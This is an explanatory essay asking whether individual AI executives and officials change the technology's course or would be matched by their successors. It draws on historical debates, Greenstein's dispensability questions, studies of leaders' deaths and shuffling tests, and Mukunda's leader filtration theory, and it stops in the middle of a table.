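# Do individual decision-makers change the course of AI, or would their replacements do the same?

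## What would it mean for an AI decision-maker to be replaceable?

A small number of people make the most visible decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). They run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, or hold government posts responsible for regulating and supplying those companies. Observers disagree about how much it matters who these people are. Some think these executives and officials steer the technology, and that different people would have taken it in another direction. Others think competition, investment and the state of the science determine its direction, so anyone in the same posts would make much the same decisions.

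In *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Pillay (2025) wrote that the decisions of private-sector leaders "matter more than ever", because companies were releasing advanced models every month and the Trump administration showed little interest in regulating them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that the people leading the technology carried a huge responsibility, probably too much. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, by contrast, said that business logic drives the companies' decisions and that races to launch have repeatedly made teams skip steps. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chief executive may bear enormous responsibility for a decision that any other chief executive would have made under the same pressure.

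The relevant posts are fairly few. Pillay covers seven company leaders: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They decide what to train, when to release it and on what terms, and they answer to boards that can sometimes dismiss them, as OpenAI's board briefly did with Altman in November 2023. Heads of research and of safety shape many choices before they reach these leaders. The chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train large models, influences who gets computing power. In government, the US president sets federal policy, the commerce secretary's department administers export controls on chips, and state governors sign or veto AI bills. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act on makers of general-purpose models, and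 the Communist Party leadership sets the direction for Chinese companies.

### The older debate

The dispute over whether individuals change history is an old one. In his 1840 lectures *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, Thomas Carlyle called the history of human achievement "at bottom the History of the Great Men", and he saw everything people had accomplished as the outward result of those men's thoughts. Barbara Kellerman's *The Hero in History* recounts that the sociologist Herbert Spencer replied that this theory breaks down on closer inspection, and that Leo Tolstoy thought Napoleon's actions were no more voluntary than a common soldier's. In a lecture reported in Murrill's *Prof. Ben Jones asks, ‘Do leaders matter?’*, the economist Benjamin Jones illustrated the sceptical view for students by comparing social and economic change to an elephant tramping through a forest,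 and leaders to ants on its back who claim to be steering.

In 1880 the philosopher William James mocked Spencer's position by asking whether, if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford-upon-Avon would have borne a duplicate of him. In 1894 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, in effect answered yes for Napoleon and other great figures. The American philosopher Sidney Hook, who recounts both arguments in *The Hero in History* (1943), objected that Engels assumed, without giving grounds, that a social need is enough to produce the person who meets it.

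Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian Marxist writing in 1898, put the determinist case more carefully. He granted that individuals sometimes have considerable influence. In the Seven Years' War, the Russian commander Buturlin's hesitation probably saved Frederick II of Prussia, and Prussian history might have gone differently if the bolder Suvorov had been in command. But Plekhanov argued that the organisation of society determines how far such influence can reach. Louis XV's personal weaknesses damaged France because he was king, and they would have had no historical significance if they had been his cook's.

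Plekhanov thought that, within those limits, individuals change the particular features of events and some of their consequences, but not the general trend. He argued that if a falling brick had killed Robespierre, the French revolutionary leader, in January 1793, somebody else, perhaps a lesser man, would have taken his place, and his party would still have lost power, a few months earlier or later. Similarly, if a bullet had killed Napoleon at the Battle of Arcole in 1796, another of France's ambitious generals would have come forward to restore order. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, judged Plekhanov's essay unsatisfactory on free will but more insightful on how much individual action matters, the part relevant to replaceability.

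Hook took a position between Carlyle and the determinists. Richard Rumbold summarised his categories in The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945). Columbus had heroic qualities but little influence, since Europeans would have reached America without him. The "eventful" man lacks such qualities but still changes what happens. An example is the emperor Constantine, whose conversion to Christianity had vast consequences. The "event-making" man changes history because of his exceptional qualities, as Lenin did when he overcame his comrades' opposition to the October Revolution. Rumbold complained that the scheme leaves out thinkers such as Rousseau and Marx. But it does separate influence from greatness. An unremarkable official who holds a key post when a major decision comes up may affect AI more than a brilliant one who holds it when little is being decided.

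### Three questions about one decision

Hook's categories classify people, but most disputes about AI concern particular decisions. The political scientist Fred Greenstein offered a more useful tool for these in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), which divides the problem into two questions. *Actor dispensability* is whether another person in the same position would have made the same decision. *Action dispensability* is whether the outcome would have come about even if the decision had been different.

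Whether an action changed the outcome is a separate question from whether someone else in the same job would have taken it. Suppose that any plausible head of an AI company would have signed a certain contract for chips, and that the company would have failed without it. Signing the contract was indispensable, but the person who signed it was replaceable. Now suppose that a chief executive turns down a military contract that her peers would have accepted, and a competitor signs it within weeks. Her character explains the refusal, but the refusal doesn't stop the army from getting the software.

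Strictly, Greenstein's question is whether an actor's personal characteristics are dispensable, a refinement people often overlook when they borrow his terms. As a rough test, he proposed imagining how the other available actors would have performed under comparable circumstances. Because the test is limited to available actors, the right comparison is with the likely successor, the person who would have held the post if the actual holder had not. That person is seldom a typical citizen or even a typical executive, because boards and parties screen candidates before they get near the top.

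Drawing on work about how people form opinions, he also noted that differences in personality are more likely to affect behaviour when an issue is vague or remote, when the debate is abstract, and when the consequences of acting are hard to assess. Decisions about untested AI systems fit that description rather well, and company leaders do differ in outlook. Pillay reports that Musk put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 20%, while Nadella said he was not at all worried about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work). But Toner's remark about business logic is a reason to doubt that such differences in opinion always lead to differences in conduct.

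A third question, which Greenstein's pair leaves out, is how long the difference lasts. Even if a decision is unusual and nobody undoes it at once, its effects may fade within a year or two. But a small difference can persist or grow in processes where early events make later steps in the same direction more likely, which economists and historians call path dependence.

### Putting the questions together

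The three questions form a chain, in which each answer assumes the one before it:

**Expected lasting effect = size of the difference × chance that the likely successor would have chosen otherwise × chance that nobody else would have cancelled the difference × share of the effect that survives**

In an invented example, the chief executive of a frontier lab delays a powerful model by six months to run more safety tests. The outcome to measure is when the public can first use a model that strong from any company. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the likely successor would have released the model on schedule and, if so, a 0.3 chance that no competitor releases an equivalent model during the delay. Suppose also that half of any remaining delay lasts after later models catch up. The expected lasting delay is then 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.54 months, or a little over two weeks.

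That figure is an average. On these assumptions, there is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) of a lasting three-month delay and an 82% chance of no lasting delay. For anyone who cares mainly about rare, large effects, the 18% matters as well as the average of 0.54.

The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the other two at their starting values.

| Factor | Starting value | Expected delay if the factor falls to 0.1 | Expected delay if the factor rises to 1 |
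|---|---|---|---|
| Successor would have chosen otherwise | 0.6 | 0.09 months | 0.90 months |
| Nobody else cancels the difference | 0.3 | 0.18 months | 1.80 months |
| Share of the effect that survives | 0.5 | 0.11 months | 1.08 months |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and if one is near zero, the person is replaceable for practical purposes whatever the other two are. A vivid account of a leader's unusual judgement therefore tells us little about whether the leader is replaceable, because it bears only on the first factor. In this example, the second factor has the most room to rise, so the best way to show that the chief executive mattered more would be to study the competitors.

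Multiplying the two average chances can mislead, because both depend on commercial pressure. Strong pressure makes it likelier that a successor would have launched on time, but also that a competitor fills the gap. Suppose pressure is strong in half of the possible situations, and there the chance that a successor would have launched on time is 0.9 and the chance that no competitor fills the gap is 0.1. In the other half, pressure is weak and the chances are 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.3, but the chance that both conditions hold is now 12% instead of 18%, and the expected lasting delay drops from 0.54 to 0.36 months. Caution at a single company therefore often achieves little in the situations where a cautious leader differs most from a likely successor.

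In a note to his article, Greenstein warned that anyone who takes the environment as given will underestimate individuals' influence, since a skilled actor can change it. The chief executive in the example might persuade competitors to run the same tests, or persuade a legislature to require them. The second factor would then depend partly on her, so an estimate of her influence that held it at 0.3 would be too low.

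### When, in what form, and whether at all

A person can be replaceable for one outcome of a decision but not for another. They may change when something happens, what form it takes, or whether it happens at all. In Plekhanov's examples, an earlier death for Robespierre would have changed when his party fell. A more peaceable general in Napoleon's place would have changed the form of events. He might have avoided uniting Europe against him and died in his palace in Paris, and then the Bourbon kings would not have come back. Plekhanov thought the revolution's final result would still have differed little.

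The Bourbons would not have shared that view, and Plekhanov conceded that for them the result would have been the opposite of what happened. His concession exposes a weakness in his distinction between features and trends, because whether an individual could have prevented an outcome depends on how specifically it is described. Almost nobody could have prevented an outcome as broad as "France gets a middle-class political order", but almost anybody could have prevented one described in enough detail. A claim that an AI leader is replaceable therefore means little until the person making it specifies which outcome they mean.

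Once several companies have the money, chips and knowledge to build a type of model, no single executive is likely to determine whether it gets built. The form it takes is less settled, because a competitor that builds it instead might run different safety tests, charge a different price, or make a different choice about whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). So the second factor may be low for the arrival of a capability and much higher for the terms on which people get it. Timing can also affect the form, since a six-month delay may put a release after an election or after a new law takes effect.

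### Why hindsight exaggerates, and what a denial has to prove

Several habits of thought make individuals look less replaceable than they are. One is studying them up close. Greenstein observed that the closer and more detailed our view of political actors, the more we see them as full individuals with particular strengths and weaknesses. A biography gives us that view of one person but seldom of the candidates who lost.

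Plekhanov described what he called an optical illusion, which makes a leader's personal influence look larger than it was. Once Napoleon had taken the role of military saviour, no other general could fill it. The other generals' abilities stayed hidden, and later observers credited Napoleon personally with the social power that had raised him to the role. The same could be true of a company's chief executive, since the deputies never get to show what they would have done with the same staff and computing power.

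In *To Look Through the Lens of the Leader*, Kellerman describes what she calls the leader attribution error, in which people credit or blame leaders for events that began elsewhere. She cites the psychologist Sonja Hunt, who suggested that people want to believe in individual action because it seems easier to understand and control than complicated circumstances. Her example is a *Financial Times* article on how Google had lost ground in AI, which focused on Pichai's shortcomings and contrasted his incremental approach with Nadella's large bets, including about $12 billion for an alliance with OpenAI. Kellerman thought Pichai deserved some blame, but she called it simplistic to blame one man for whatever had gone wrong. She did not estimate how Google would have fared under someone else, so her point weakens the newspaper's reasoning but does not settle how much Pichai mattered. The error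 is easy to make, even for Kellerman. When she placed Donald Trump among Hook's event-making men at the end of his first term, much of her case was that he had consumed public attention for four years, which does not compare him with another president.

None of this establishes that leaders are replaceable. "Someone else would have done it" is a causal claim and needs the same kind of evidence as "only she could have done it." Engels had none. Plekhanov did better by naming generals whom contemporaries had considered for Napoleon's role, but he could only assert that one of them would have succeeded. He also wrote that the early deaths of talented people can stop an artistic movement only if the movement is too shallow to produce new talent. Without an independent measure of depth, no movement that stopped after such deaths could count as evidence against him. Greenstein saw that the opposite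 argument has a similar problem, because nobody can show that a situation was open to one person's influence merely by pointing out that one person changed it.

To judge whether an AI decision-maker was replaceable, researchers would need to know who the likely successor was and have a record of what that person wanted before the outcome was known. They would also need evidence that a competitor had the staff, chips and motive to act, and an estimate of how long it would have needed. Such records are often private, and people revise their recollections once they know how things turned out. Natural experiments avoid part of this problem. These are changes that happen for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, such as a leader's sudden death from illness. Researchers can then compare what happens under the actual successor with what came before.

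## What happens when leaders are removed by chance?

Comparing results before and after a change of leader does not show what the leader contributed, because bad results often cause the change. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) used data on about 125 countries from 1951 to 2014 and found that when growth was one percentage point lower, the chance of a new leader that year was half a percentage point higher. If bad luck causes a recession, voters throw out the government, and the economy then recovers as it would have anyway, the new leader will look better than the old one even though neither had any effect.

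Deaths from illness or accident largely avoid this problem, because heart attacks and plane crashes don't depend on last year's growth. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used such deaths to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. This is a demanding test of whether leaders matter, since a leader might change many policies without affecting growth across the whole economy.

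### Fifty-seven deaths in office

The economists Jones and Olken listed 1,108 national leaders who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Assassins killed 28, whom they excluded because changes in the country may have motivated the killers. Another 65 leaders died of natural causes, most often heart disease, and 12 died in accidents, eight of them air crashes. Of these 77 deaths, 62 had enough growth data from before and after. They cut the sample to 57 by dropping five deaths that came shortly after the death of another leader of the same country, as in India, where Lal Bahadur Shastri died two years after Jawaharlal Nehru.

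Economic growth in the previous year did not predict when these deaths occurred, as expected if their timing was random. The leaders who died were eight years older than the typical leader in power but otherwise broadly similar.

Economic growth rose sharply after some leaders died. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In China, it averaged 1.7% under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death in 1976. But growth hardly changed after many of the other deaths, and it often speeds up or slows down while the same person stays in charge. So the test of whether leaders affect growth is whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally does.

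For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They could not simply average the changes, because losing a good leader should lower growth and losing a bad one should raise it. The average change was in fact −0.1 percentage points, or almost nothing. So they squared each change and divided it by the amount they would expect if leaders made no difference. In its simplest form, their statistic is:

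**J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² ÷ T)]**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the country's annual growth (how much it usually varies from year to year), and T is the number of years on each side, five. A J of 1 means growth changed no more around the deaths than at other times.

They found a J of 1.31. If leaders made no difference, chance alone would produce a J that high 5.7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. A second test ranked the change around each death against changes in the same country in other years, and gave a probability of 1.7%. Among the 47 leaders who had held office for at least two years, the two probabilities fell to 3.9% and 0.4%. When the economists moved the comparison back five or six years, to periods when nobody had died, they found nothing unusual. These results are fairly good evidence that leaders affect growth, though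 they come from only a few dozen people.

To estimate the size of the effect, Jones and Olken assumed that each leader adds or subtracts a constant amount of annual growth while in office. The standard deviation of that amount across leaders is:

**θ = σ × √[(J − 1) ÷ (T × (1 − ρ))]**

ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If ρ is zero and σ is 6.0 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore raise growth by about 1.5 points a year, which would make a country nearly 8% richer after five years than it would otherwise have been.

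A leader's death shows how much the leader differed from their successor, not how much power the leader had. The estimate of each leader's influence, θ, therefore depends on ρ, the correlation between successive leaders. If ρ were 0.75 instead of zero, the same 57 deaths would imply a θ of about 2.9 points, twice as large, but successive leaders would be so alike that replacing one with another changed growth no more than if ρ were zero. If successors were nearly identical, the test would find no effect, however powerful the leaders were. In Greenstein's terms, a positive result means that, on average, neither the actors nor their actions were dispensable, but a negative result does not show which of the two was.

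The person who takes over after a leader dies is also not quite the same as the person who would probably have led in their place. Mao had governed for almost 27 years when he died. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978, inherited a country that Mao had shaped, so we cannot infer from his record what he would have done in Mao's place in 1949.

### Leadership or luck

A sudden death may disturb an economy even when the old and new leaders are equally good. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, showed in simulations that this disruption could produce false evidence of leader effects in the test based on deaths. They also cited Besley and colleagues, who found that annual growth fell by an average of 0.2 points in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. If successors were randomly better or worse than their predecessors, average growth should not fall.

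Jones and Olken had partly guarded against the effects of disruption by repeating their tests without the first year or two after each death. With two years left out, the result of the first test was much the same (6.7%), but the result of the ranking test was no longer clear (17%). The results for autocrats held up better, and growth rose slightly after their deaths, by an average of 0.4 points a year, whereas disruption would have lowered it. Disruption may therefore explain part of the overall result, but it is a poor explanation for the results for autocrats.

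Berry and Fowler's own method uses every leader, including those who lost elections or retired. They first calculate r², the share of the variation in an outcome that disappears once each leader is allowed a separate average. A high r² does not by itself show that leaders matter. For the mayors of large US cities, Berry and Fowler obtained an r² of 0.608 for changes in local employment, as if mayors accounted for 61% of the variation. They then shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served, keeping every mayor's time in office the same length, and the average r² was 0.606. The shuffled terms fit the employment data almost as well as the real ones because local booms and slumps last for years and some mayor is always in office.

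The test therefore compares the real order of leaders with many shuffled ones. In an invented example, growth is 1%, 1% and 4% over three years. Leader A serves for the first two years and leader B for the third. Giving each leader a separate average fits the figures perfectly, so r² is 1. If B had served first and A for the last two years, A's average would be 2.5%, which fits neither of A's years well, and r² would be 0.25. Two leaders are too few to prove anything, because they can be arranged in only two orders. But if the real order fits better than most of the shuffled ones across many countries, growth must tend to change when leaders do.

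For national leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real order gave an r² of 0.275, while the shuffled orders averaged 0.244. Only three shuffles in a thousand gave a higher r² than the real order. The method can detect effects that don't exist if voters dismiss leaders for bad luck. But when Berry and Fowler simulated countries where leaders had no effect and turnover was as sensitive to growth as it really is, the method falsely detected an effect 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Smith and Gray (2021) adapted the test to pre-modern history in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* and found that it also performed well on simulated data.

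The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Berry and Fowler attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to leaders, and conclude that a leader one standard deviation above average adds 1.5 points of growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. But 1.5 is roughly 24% of 6.0, the standard deviation of growth in their data. If the 24% is a share of the variance, which is what r² normally measures, they should have multiplied by its square root, which gives about 2.9 points. An effect of 1.5 points would account for only about 6% of the variance. Both studies found that leaders matter, but their estimates may match so closely only because of how Berry and Fowler did this calculation.

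### Constraints on leaders

Leaders should matter more where fewer people can stop them. Jones and Olken tested this by grouping the deaths by each country's political system in the year before. If leaders made no difference, J would be expected to equal 1. It was 1.62 for 29 autocrats, which implies that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. For 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00.

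Differences among the autocrats support the same conclusion. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, but not detectably after the deaths of 15 whose countries had parties. The first result would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. Effects were also much stronger in countries without a legislature. In the poorest countries, however, the economists found no leader effects on average. They suggested that a weak state may leave even an autocrat little able to influence the economy. If so, discretion (the range of choices a leader can make without being stopped) helps a leader only if they have an organisation that can carry those choices out.

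Later studies, using other methods, lean in the same direction:

| Study | Measure | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | How much growth changed around deaths (1 = no more than usual) | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Berry and Fowler | Share of variation in growth attributed to leaders | 23% | 0% |
| Easterly and Pennings | Standard deviation of leaders' contributions to annual growth | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |

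The three studies cover many of the same countries and decades, so they don't confirm the pattern independently. The gap that Easterly and Pennings found is also small enough that it could be due to chance. They counted countries that had moved between systems as autocracies, whereas Berry and Fowler put such countries in a separate group and found leader effects there too. Besides placing different limits on their leaders, autocracies and democracies choose them in different ways, and democracies can more easily remove bad ones. The studies therefore support a link between discretion and leader effects, but they don't separate the effect of discretion from the effect of how each system selects its leaders.

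Greater influence can also be harmful. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and counted the autocrats under whom growth was significantly above or below the overall average. By chance alone, about 2.5% should have fallen into each group. The above-average group contained 3.3% of autocrats, which is within the range of chance, and the below-average group contained 6.8%, which is outside that range.

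Rizio and Skali's basic comparison measures every autocrat against average growth across all countries and years, so someone who inherits a slow-growing country may look bad without having done anything. But they also compared growth before and after each of these autocrats took power. Growth fell under the bad ones, but under the seemingly good ones, growth over the next five or ten years was no different from before, which suggests that they had taken over economies that were already doing well.

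However, autocrats do not come to power at random, and how they take power can itself cause damage. In Easterly and Pennings's estimates, the national leader with the worst effect on growth was General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991. Foreign governments responded with trade sanctions that severely damaged the economy. His decision to seize power had an enormous effect, but much of it came through other governments' reactions, and little of it was due to his skill at managing an economy.

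### Policies that leaders control more directly

Leaders might change particular policies even where they do not change growth. Jones and Olken found that inflation shifted significantly after the deaths of autocrats, though not after the deaths of democratic leaders. The broad money supply shifted too. They connected this with Christina and David Romer's finding that different heads of the US Federal Reserve were associated with different monetary policies. Where a central bank has little independence, the national leader's views may matter more than the central banker's.

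The evidence on other policies was thin. The two tests gave conflicting results for government spending, and trade showed no clear overall change. Tariff figures were available for only 16 of the 57 deaths. Wars and civil conflicts showed no unusual change either, but they are rare enough that the economists may have missed a real effect.

State governors in the US provide a larger sample. Berry and Fowler found that governors affected property crime, the money their states raised and the federal aid those states received. They found no good evidence that governors affected incomes or employment. The effects on public finance and crime hardly changed after Berry and Fowler removed average differences between Democrats and Republicans, so governors of the same state and party appear to differ enough to alter some policies. That matters for replaceability because a governor's likely successor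 may well come from the same party.

Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes tested, including city salaries and crime, even though they appoint police chiefs. Berry and Fowler thought mayors might lack control over what happens in their cities, but they had complete records for only 70 cities, which made their test less sensitive.

### Why a track record reveals little about one person

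Researchers use all of these tests to find out whether leaders differ in general. Working out which leaders were good or bad is much harder. Easterly and Pennings tried to do it for 646 national leaders who had held office for at least three years, borrowing a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores. For 602 of the leaders, or 93%, they could not tell whether the leader had raised economic growth, lowered it or done neither.

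The difficulty is that growth varies much more from year to year than leaders do. The standard deviation of leaders' contributions was about 1.3 percentage points, while that of ordinary annual fluctuations was about 4.6. If growth under a new prime minister is three points above normal for four years, most of the difference is probably luck. Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the best estimate multiplies it by:

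**weight = leader variance ÷ (leader variance + noise variance ÷ years in office)**

In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings used rounded standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders and 5 for noise. With those figures, the weight after four years is 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 6.25), or 0.26, and the prime minister would get credit for about 0.8 of the three points. The weight would reach one half after about 11 years in office.

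Giving leaders credit for all the growth while they were in charge is a less accurate way to estimate their contributions than assuming they were all equally good. In the simulations, where the true contributions were known, the first method had a typical error of 3.2 percentage points and the second had 1.5. Even the best method only reduced the error to 1.3.

Seretse Khama, the first leader of independent Botswana, came first in the adjusted rankings, which supports his reputation. Botswana's economy grew by 9.6% a year per person under him, and the economists credited him with about 3.3 percentage points of that. But they could not distinguish Deng Xiaoping's contribution from zero, because growth in China fluctuates a lot and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. They acknowledged that the method would give too little credit to a leader who changed a country permanently, and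 named Deng and Nelson Mandela as possible examples.

Even a clear result can credit the wrong person. Emílio Médici ranked eighth for his years as president of Brazil, but many people credit the economic boom of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. The method attributes everything that happens under a government to its leader. In a company, it would have the same trouble separating the chief executive's effect from that of the head of research.

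Separating one person's ability from luck can take years of results, as American football shows. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good. In only five did any coach match the 17-season record of New England Patriots coach Bill Belichick, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for his success. But in 62% of the simulated leagues, at least one coach did as well by chance as the best first-season coach in the sport's history. No coach's record was good enough to rule out luck until the fifth season.

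The researchers compared Belichick with the luckiest coach in each imaginary league, not with a randomly chosen one, because people had singled him out for his success. Applying the same correction to a famous technology executive means estimating how likely it was that at least one of the people running similar companies would have been that successful, even if they were all equally able.

### Chief executives

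Companies offer far more cases to study than countries do, but boards seldom replace chief executives at random. Many researchers have instead calculated how much of the variation in profits or other results is associated with who the chief executive is. These studies typically report large effects. Harvard's *How much do leaders matter?* cites an estimate that chief executives explain 14% of a company's profitability. It also cites a Stanford study in which chief executives credited themselves with 30% of company performance and directors credited them with 40%.

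Such calculations have the same problem as the mayors' r² of 0.608. Profits fluctuate, so if researchers give every chief executive a separate average, some averages will be high or low by luck. Markus Fitza (2014) argued that earlier studies had therefore overstated the influence of chief executives. As Berry and Fowler describe it, he proposed repeating the calculation with randomly generated results to see how large an effect appears when none exists. Berry and Fowler thought this was useful but insufficient, because real companies have long runs of success and failure that may have nothing to do with who is in charge. In purely random figures, a good year is no more likely after a good year than after a bad one.

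The same criticism applies to an influential study by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003), who estimated the effects of individual managers on company policies. They used a version of r² that corrects for the number of managers in the calculation. In the view of Berry and Fowler, this deals with some of the random noise but not with long-running trends. The two political scientists took the nine outcomes that most interested Bertrand and Schoar and applied their shuffling test to nearly 600 large US companies, using data from 1970 onwards:

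| Outcome | r² with real order | Average r² with shuffled orders | Shuffles that beat the real order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 0.131 | 0.152 | 68% |
| Investment | 0.126 | 0.136 | 73% |
| Cash holdings | 0.169 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Interest coverage | 0.269 | 0.203 | 13% |
| Leverage (use of debt) | 0.164 | 0.221 | 51% |
| Advertising | 0.177 | 0.179 | 51% |
| Selling and administrative costs | 0.572 | 0.253 | 6% |
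| Return on assets | 0.136 | 0.147 | 41% |
| Operating return on assets | 0.147 | 0.168 | 71% |

Of the nine tests, only the one for cash holdings passed the usual 5% threshold. If the tests were independent and chief executives had no effect on any of the outcomes, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one test passing. For the two measures of profitability, the real order of chief executives fitted the data no better than the average shuffled order.

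This seriously challenges the larger estimates, but it doesn't show that chief executives have no effect. In simulations, the test reliably detected leader effects in most settings once they made up 15% of the variation, but it often missed effects of 5%. If the 14% estimate for profits is on the same scale, the test would probably have detected an effect that large, but it could have missed a smaller one. The result for selling and administrative costs also came close to the threshold, with a large gap between the real and shuffled figures, so chief executives may well differ in how much they spend on overheads.

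Another approach is to follow people who change posts and see whether results change with them. Yao and Zhang did this for Chinese city leaders, who regularly move between cities, but according to Berry and Fowler, Yao and Zhang's results varied with the statistical test they used. The approach has a problem with company executives, because a board that hires a known cost-cutter has usually already decided to cut costs. If spending then falls, the executive's habits and the board's wishes explain it equally well, and another candidate with the same instructions might have made the same cuts.

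Studying sudden deaths would avoid much of this difficulty, as it does for countries. Jones and Olken cite a 1985 study in which Bruce Johnson and colleagues examined how share prices respond when executives die unexpectedly. But a fall in the share price after a death shows only that investors expected the successor to do worse, not whether the successor did.

### What carries over to AI

The finding that leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints is probably the most useful one for AI. It suggests looking at who can stop a particular decision before looking at the character of the person making it. In this respect, a founder with voting control is closer to a ruler without a legislature than to a US governor. A hired chief executive whose board, investors and main supplier can all object has less room to act differently from a likely successor. But the studies of countries only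 compare internal limits such as parties and legislatures, while competitors also limit what the head of a technology company can do, even one who controls the board.

The choice of outcome to study also matters. Growth and profit are broad and have many causes, while most disputes about AI leaders concern narrower things, such as which tests a company runs before a release or whether it sells to an army. Leaders can affect how an organisation does something without affecting how well it competes. In US college basketball, Berry and Fowler found that coaches had larger effects on the number of points their teams scored and conceded than on the margin between the two. Some coaches prefer a fast game in which both sides score heavily, and others prefer a slow one. This may not apply to companies, though, because investment and debt are also choices about how to run a company, and chief executives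 have almost no measurable effect on either.

None of these studies tracks a leader's effects for long. Jones and Olken looked at the five years on each side of a death, and Berry and Fowler assumed that leaders affect outcomes only in the years when they serve. If a leader's reform paid off ten years later, both methods would miss it and might attribute it to a successor. Small average effects on growth or profit are therefore weak evidence against influence that persists or grows through path dependence.

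The studies also cannot settle arguments about a particular person. The seven company leaders in Pillay's account are far too few for a shuffling test, and their companies have changed leaders too rarely. An average effect, whether large or close to zero, would not show whether any one of them is replaceable. One or two could matter enormously even if the average were close to zero.

Democratic leaders and chief executives may show so little effect because they have little room to act, or because voters and boards keep choosing people who would act in much the same way. Berry and Fowler stress that, in the second case, putting a random person in charge could still change results a great deal. An AI company whose board began to recruit from outside the usual pool might therefore behave quite differently, even if decades of data on ordinary successions suggested that its chief executive hardly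 mattered.

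## Does selection make successors alike?

Before someone becomes a president or chief executive, other people have usually spent years deciding whether to promote, nominate or fund them. If those people reject anyone unusual, the remaining candidates would all do roughly the same thing in office, so a leader could be replaceable even with plenty of discretion. Competition between organisations could have a similar effect. If companies or countries that refuse a useful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, the survivors will behave alike even if their leaders think differently.

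When candidates are screened, the likely successor would have made the same decision, so the actor is dispensable in Greenstein's terms. Competition makes the action dispensable instead, because a different decision would not have changed the outcome for long. A founder who never faced a selection committee may therefore be quite unlike any likely successor and still be unable to change what the industry builds.

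### How screening produces interchangeable leaders

In *The paths of glory* (2011), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda proposed Leader Filtration Theory. An institution first evaluates candidates and filters them until those left are very similar to one another. The winner then faces constraints from inside and outside the organisation. According to the theory, individuals have a very large effect only if they bypassed the filter and then face weak constraints. This fits the finding that leaders matter more where fewer people can stop them.

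Some organisations filter candidates for leadership more tightly than others. *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012), a review of Mukunda's book *Indispensable*, lists the armed forces, the government of Singapore and General Electric as his examples of tight filters. Every general has climbed the same ranks, and the army has had decades to remove officers who alarm their superiors. Mukunda calls the typical product of such a system a "modal" leader. If the favourite drops out, the organisation appoints someone very like them.

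American presidential elections filter candidates loosely, and so do venture capitalists when they vet entrepreneurs. In *Picking Presidents*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of a later book, Mukunda also counts chief executives as unfiltered if they inherit the job or come from outside the company. His example of a filtered chief executive is Tim Cook, who had worked at Apple for years before taking charge.

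The theory predicts that the best and the worst leaders reach their positions by the same route. Evaluators can see that a candidate departs from the norm, but they often can't tell whether the departure will be brilliant or disastrous, so a strict filter removes both kinds. In *Being the Best Leader for the Situation*, an interview with Fox, Mukunda gave the example of Steve Jobs, asking whether anyone would hire a chief executive who could not work with others and had nearly bankrupted his company by obsessing over the colour of its factories' staircases. A sensible board would say no. Mukunda advised successful organisations to promote insiders and failing ones to gamble.

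Neville Chamberlain and Winston Churchill illustrate both stages. Mukunda classes Chamberlain as filtered and argues that the other plausible prime ministers would also have tried to appease Germany. When Chamberlain's preferences differed from those of his colleagues, British policy followed theirs. Churchill was unfiltered, and once he took office, his unusual preferences determined what Britain did. Mukunda told Fox that Churchill was the wrong person for almost every situation, but that for two weeks in May 1940 he was the only man who could have kept Britain in the war.

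### What a filter does to the range of candidates

A simple model shows how much a filter can achieve. Suppose the candidates to run an AI company differ in how willing they are to delay a product for safety tests. Their willingness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The board distrusts both recklessness and extreme caution, so it accepts only candidates within a distance *c* of the mean. The variance among those it accepts is:

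**variance = 1 − 2cφ(c) ÷ [2Φ(c) − 1]**

Here φ(c) is the height of the curve at *c*, and Φ(c) is the share of candidates below *c*. If *c* is 0.5, the variance is 1 − 0.352 ÷ 0.383, or about 0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.28. Two people picked at random from the whole field would differ by 1.13 on average, and two from the accepted group by about 0.33.

Real filters may exclude candidates at only one extreme. Investors in a hurry, for example, may object to caution but not to recklessness. The table compares the board's filter with two one-sided filters.

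| Candidates accepted | Share of the field | Average willingness to delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
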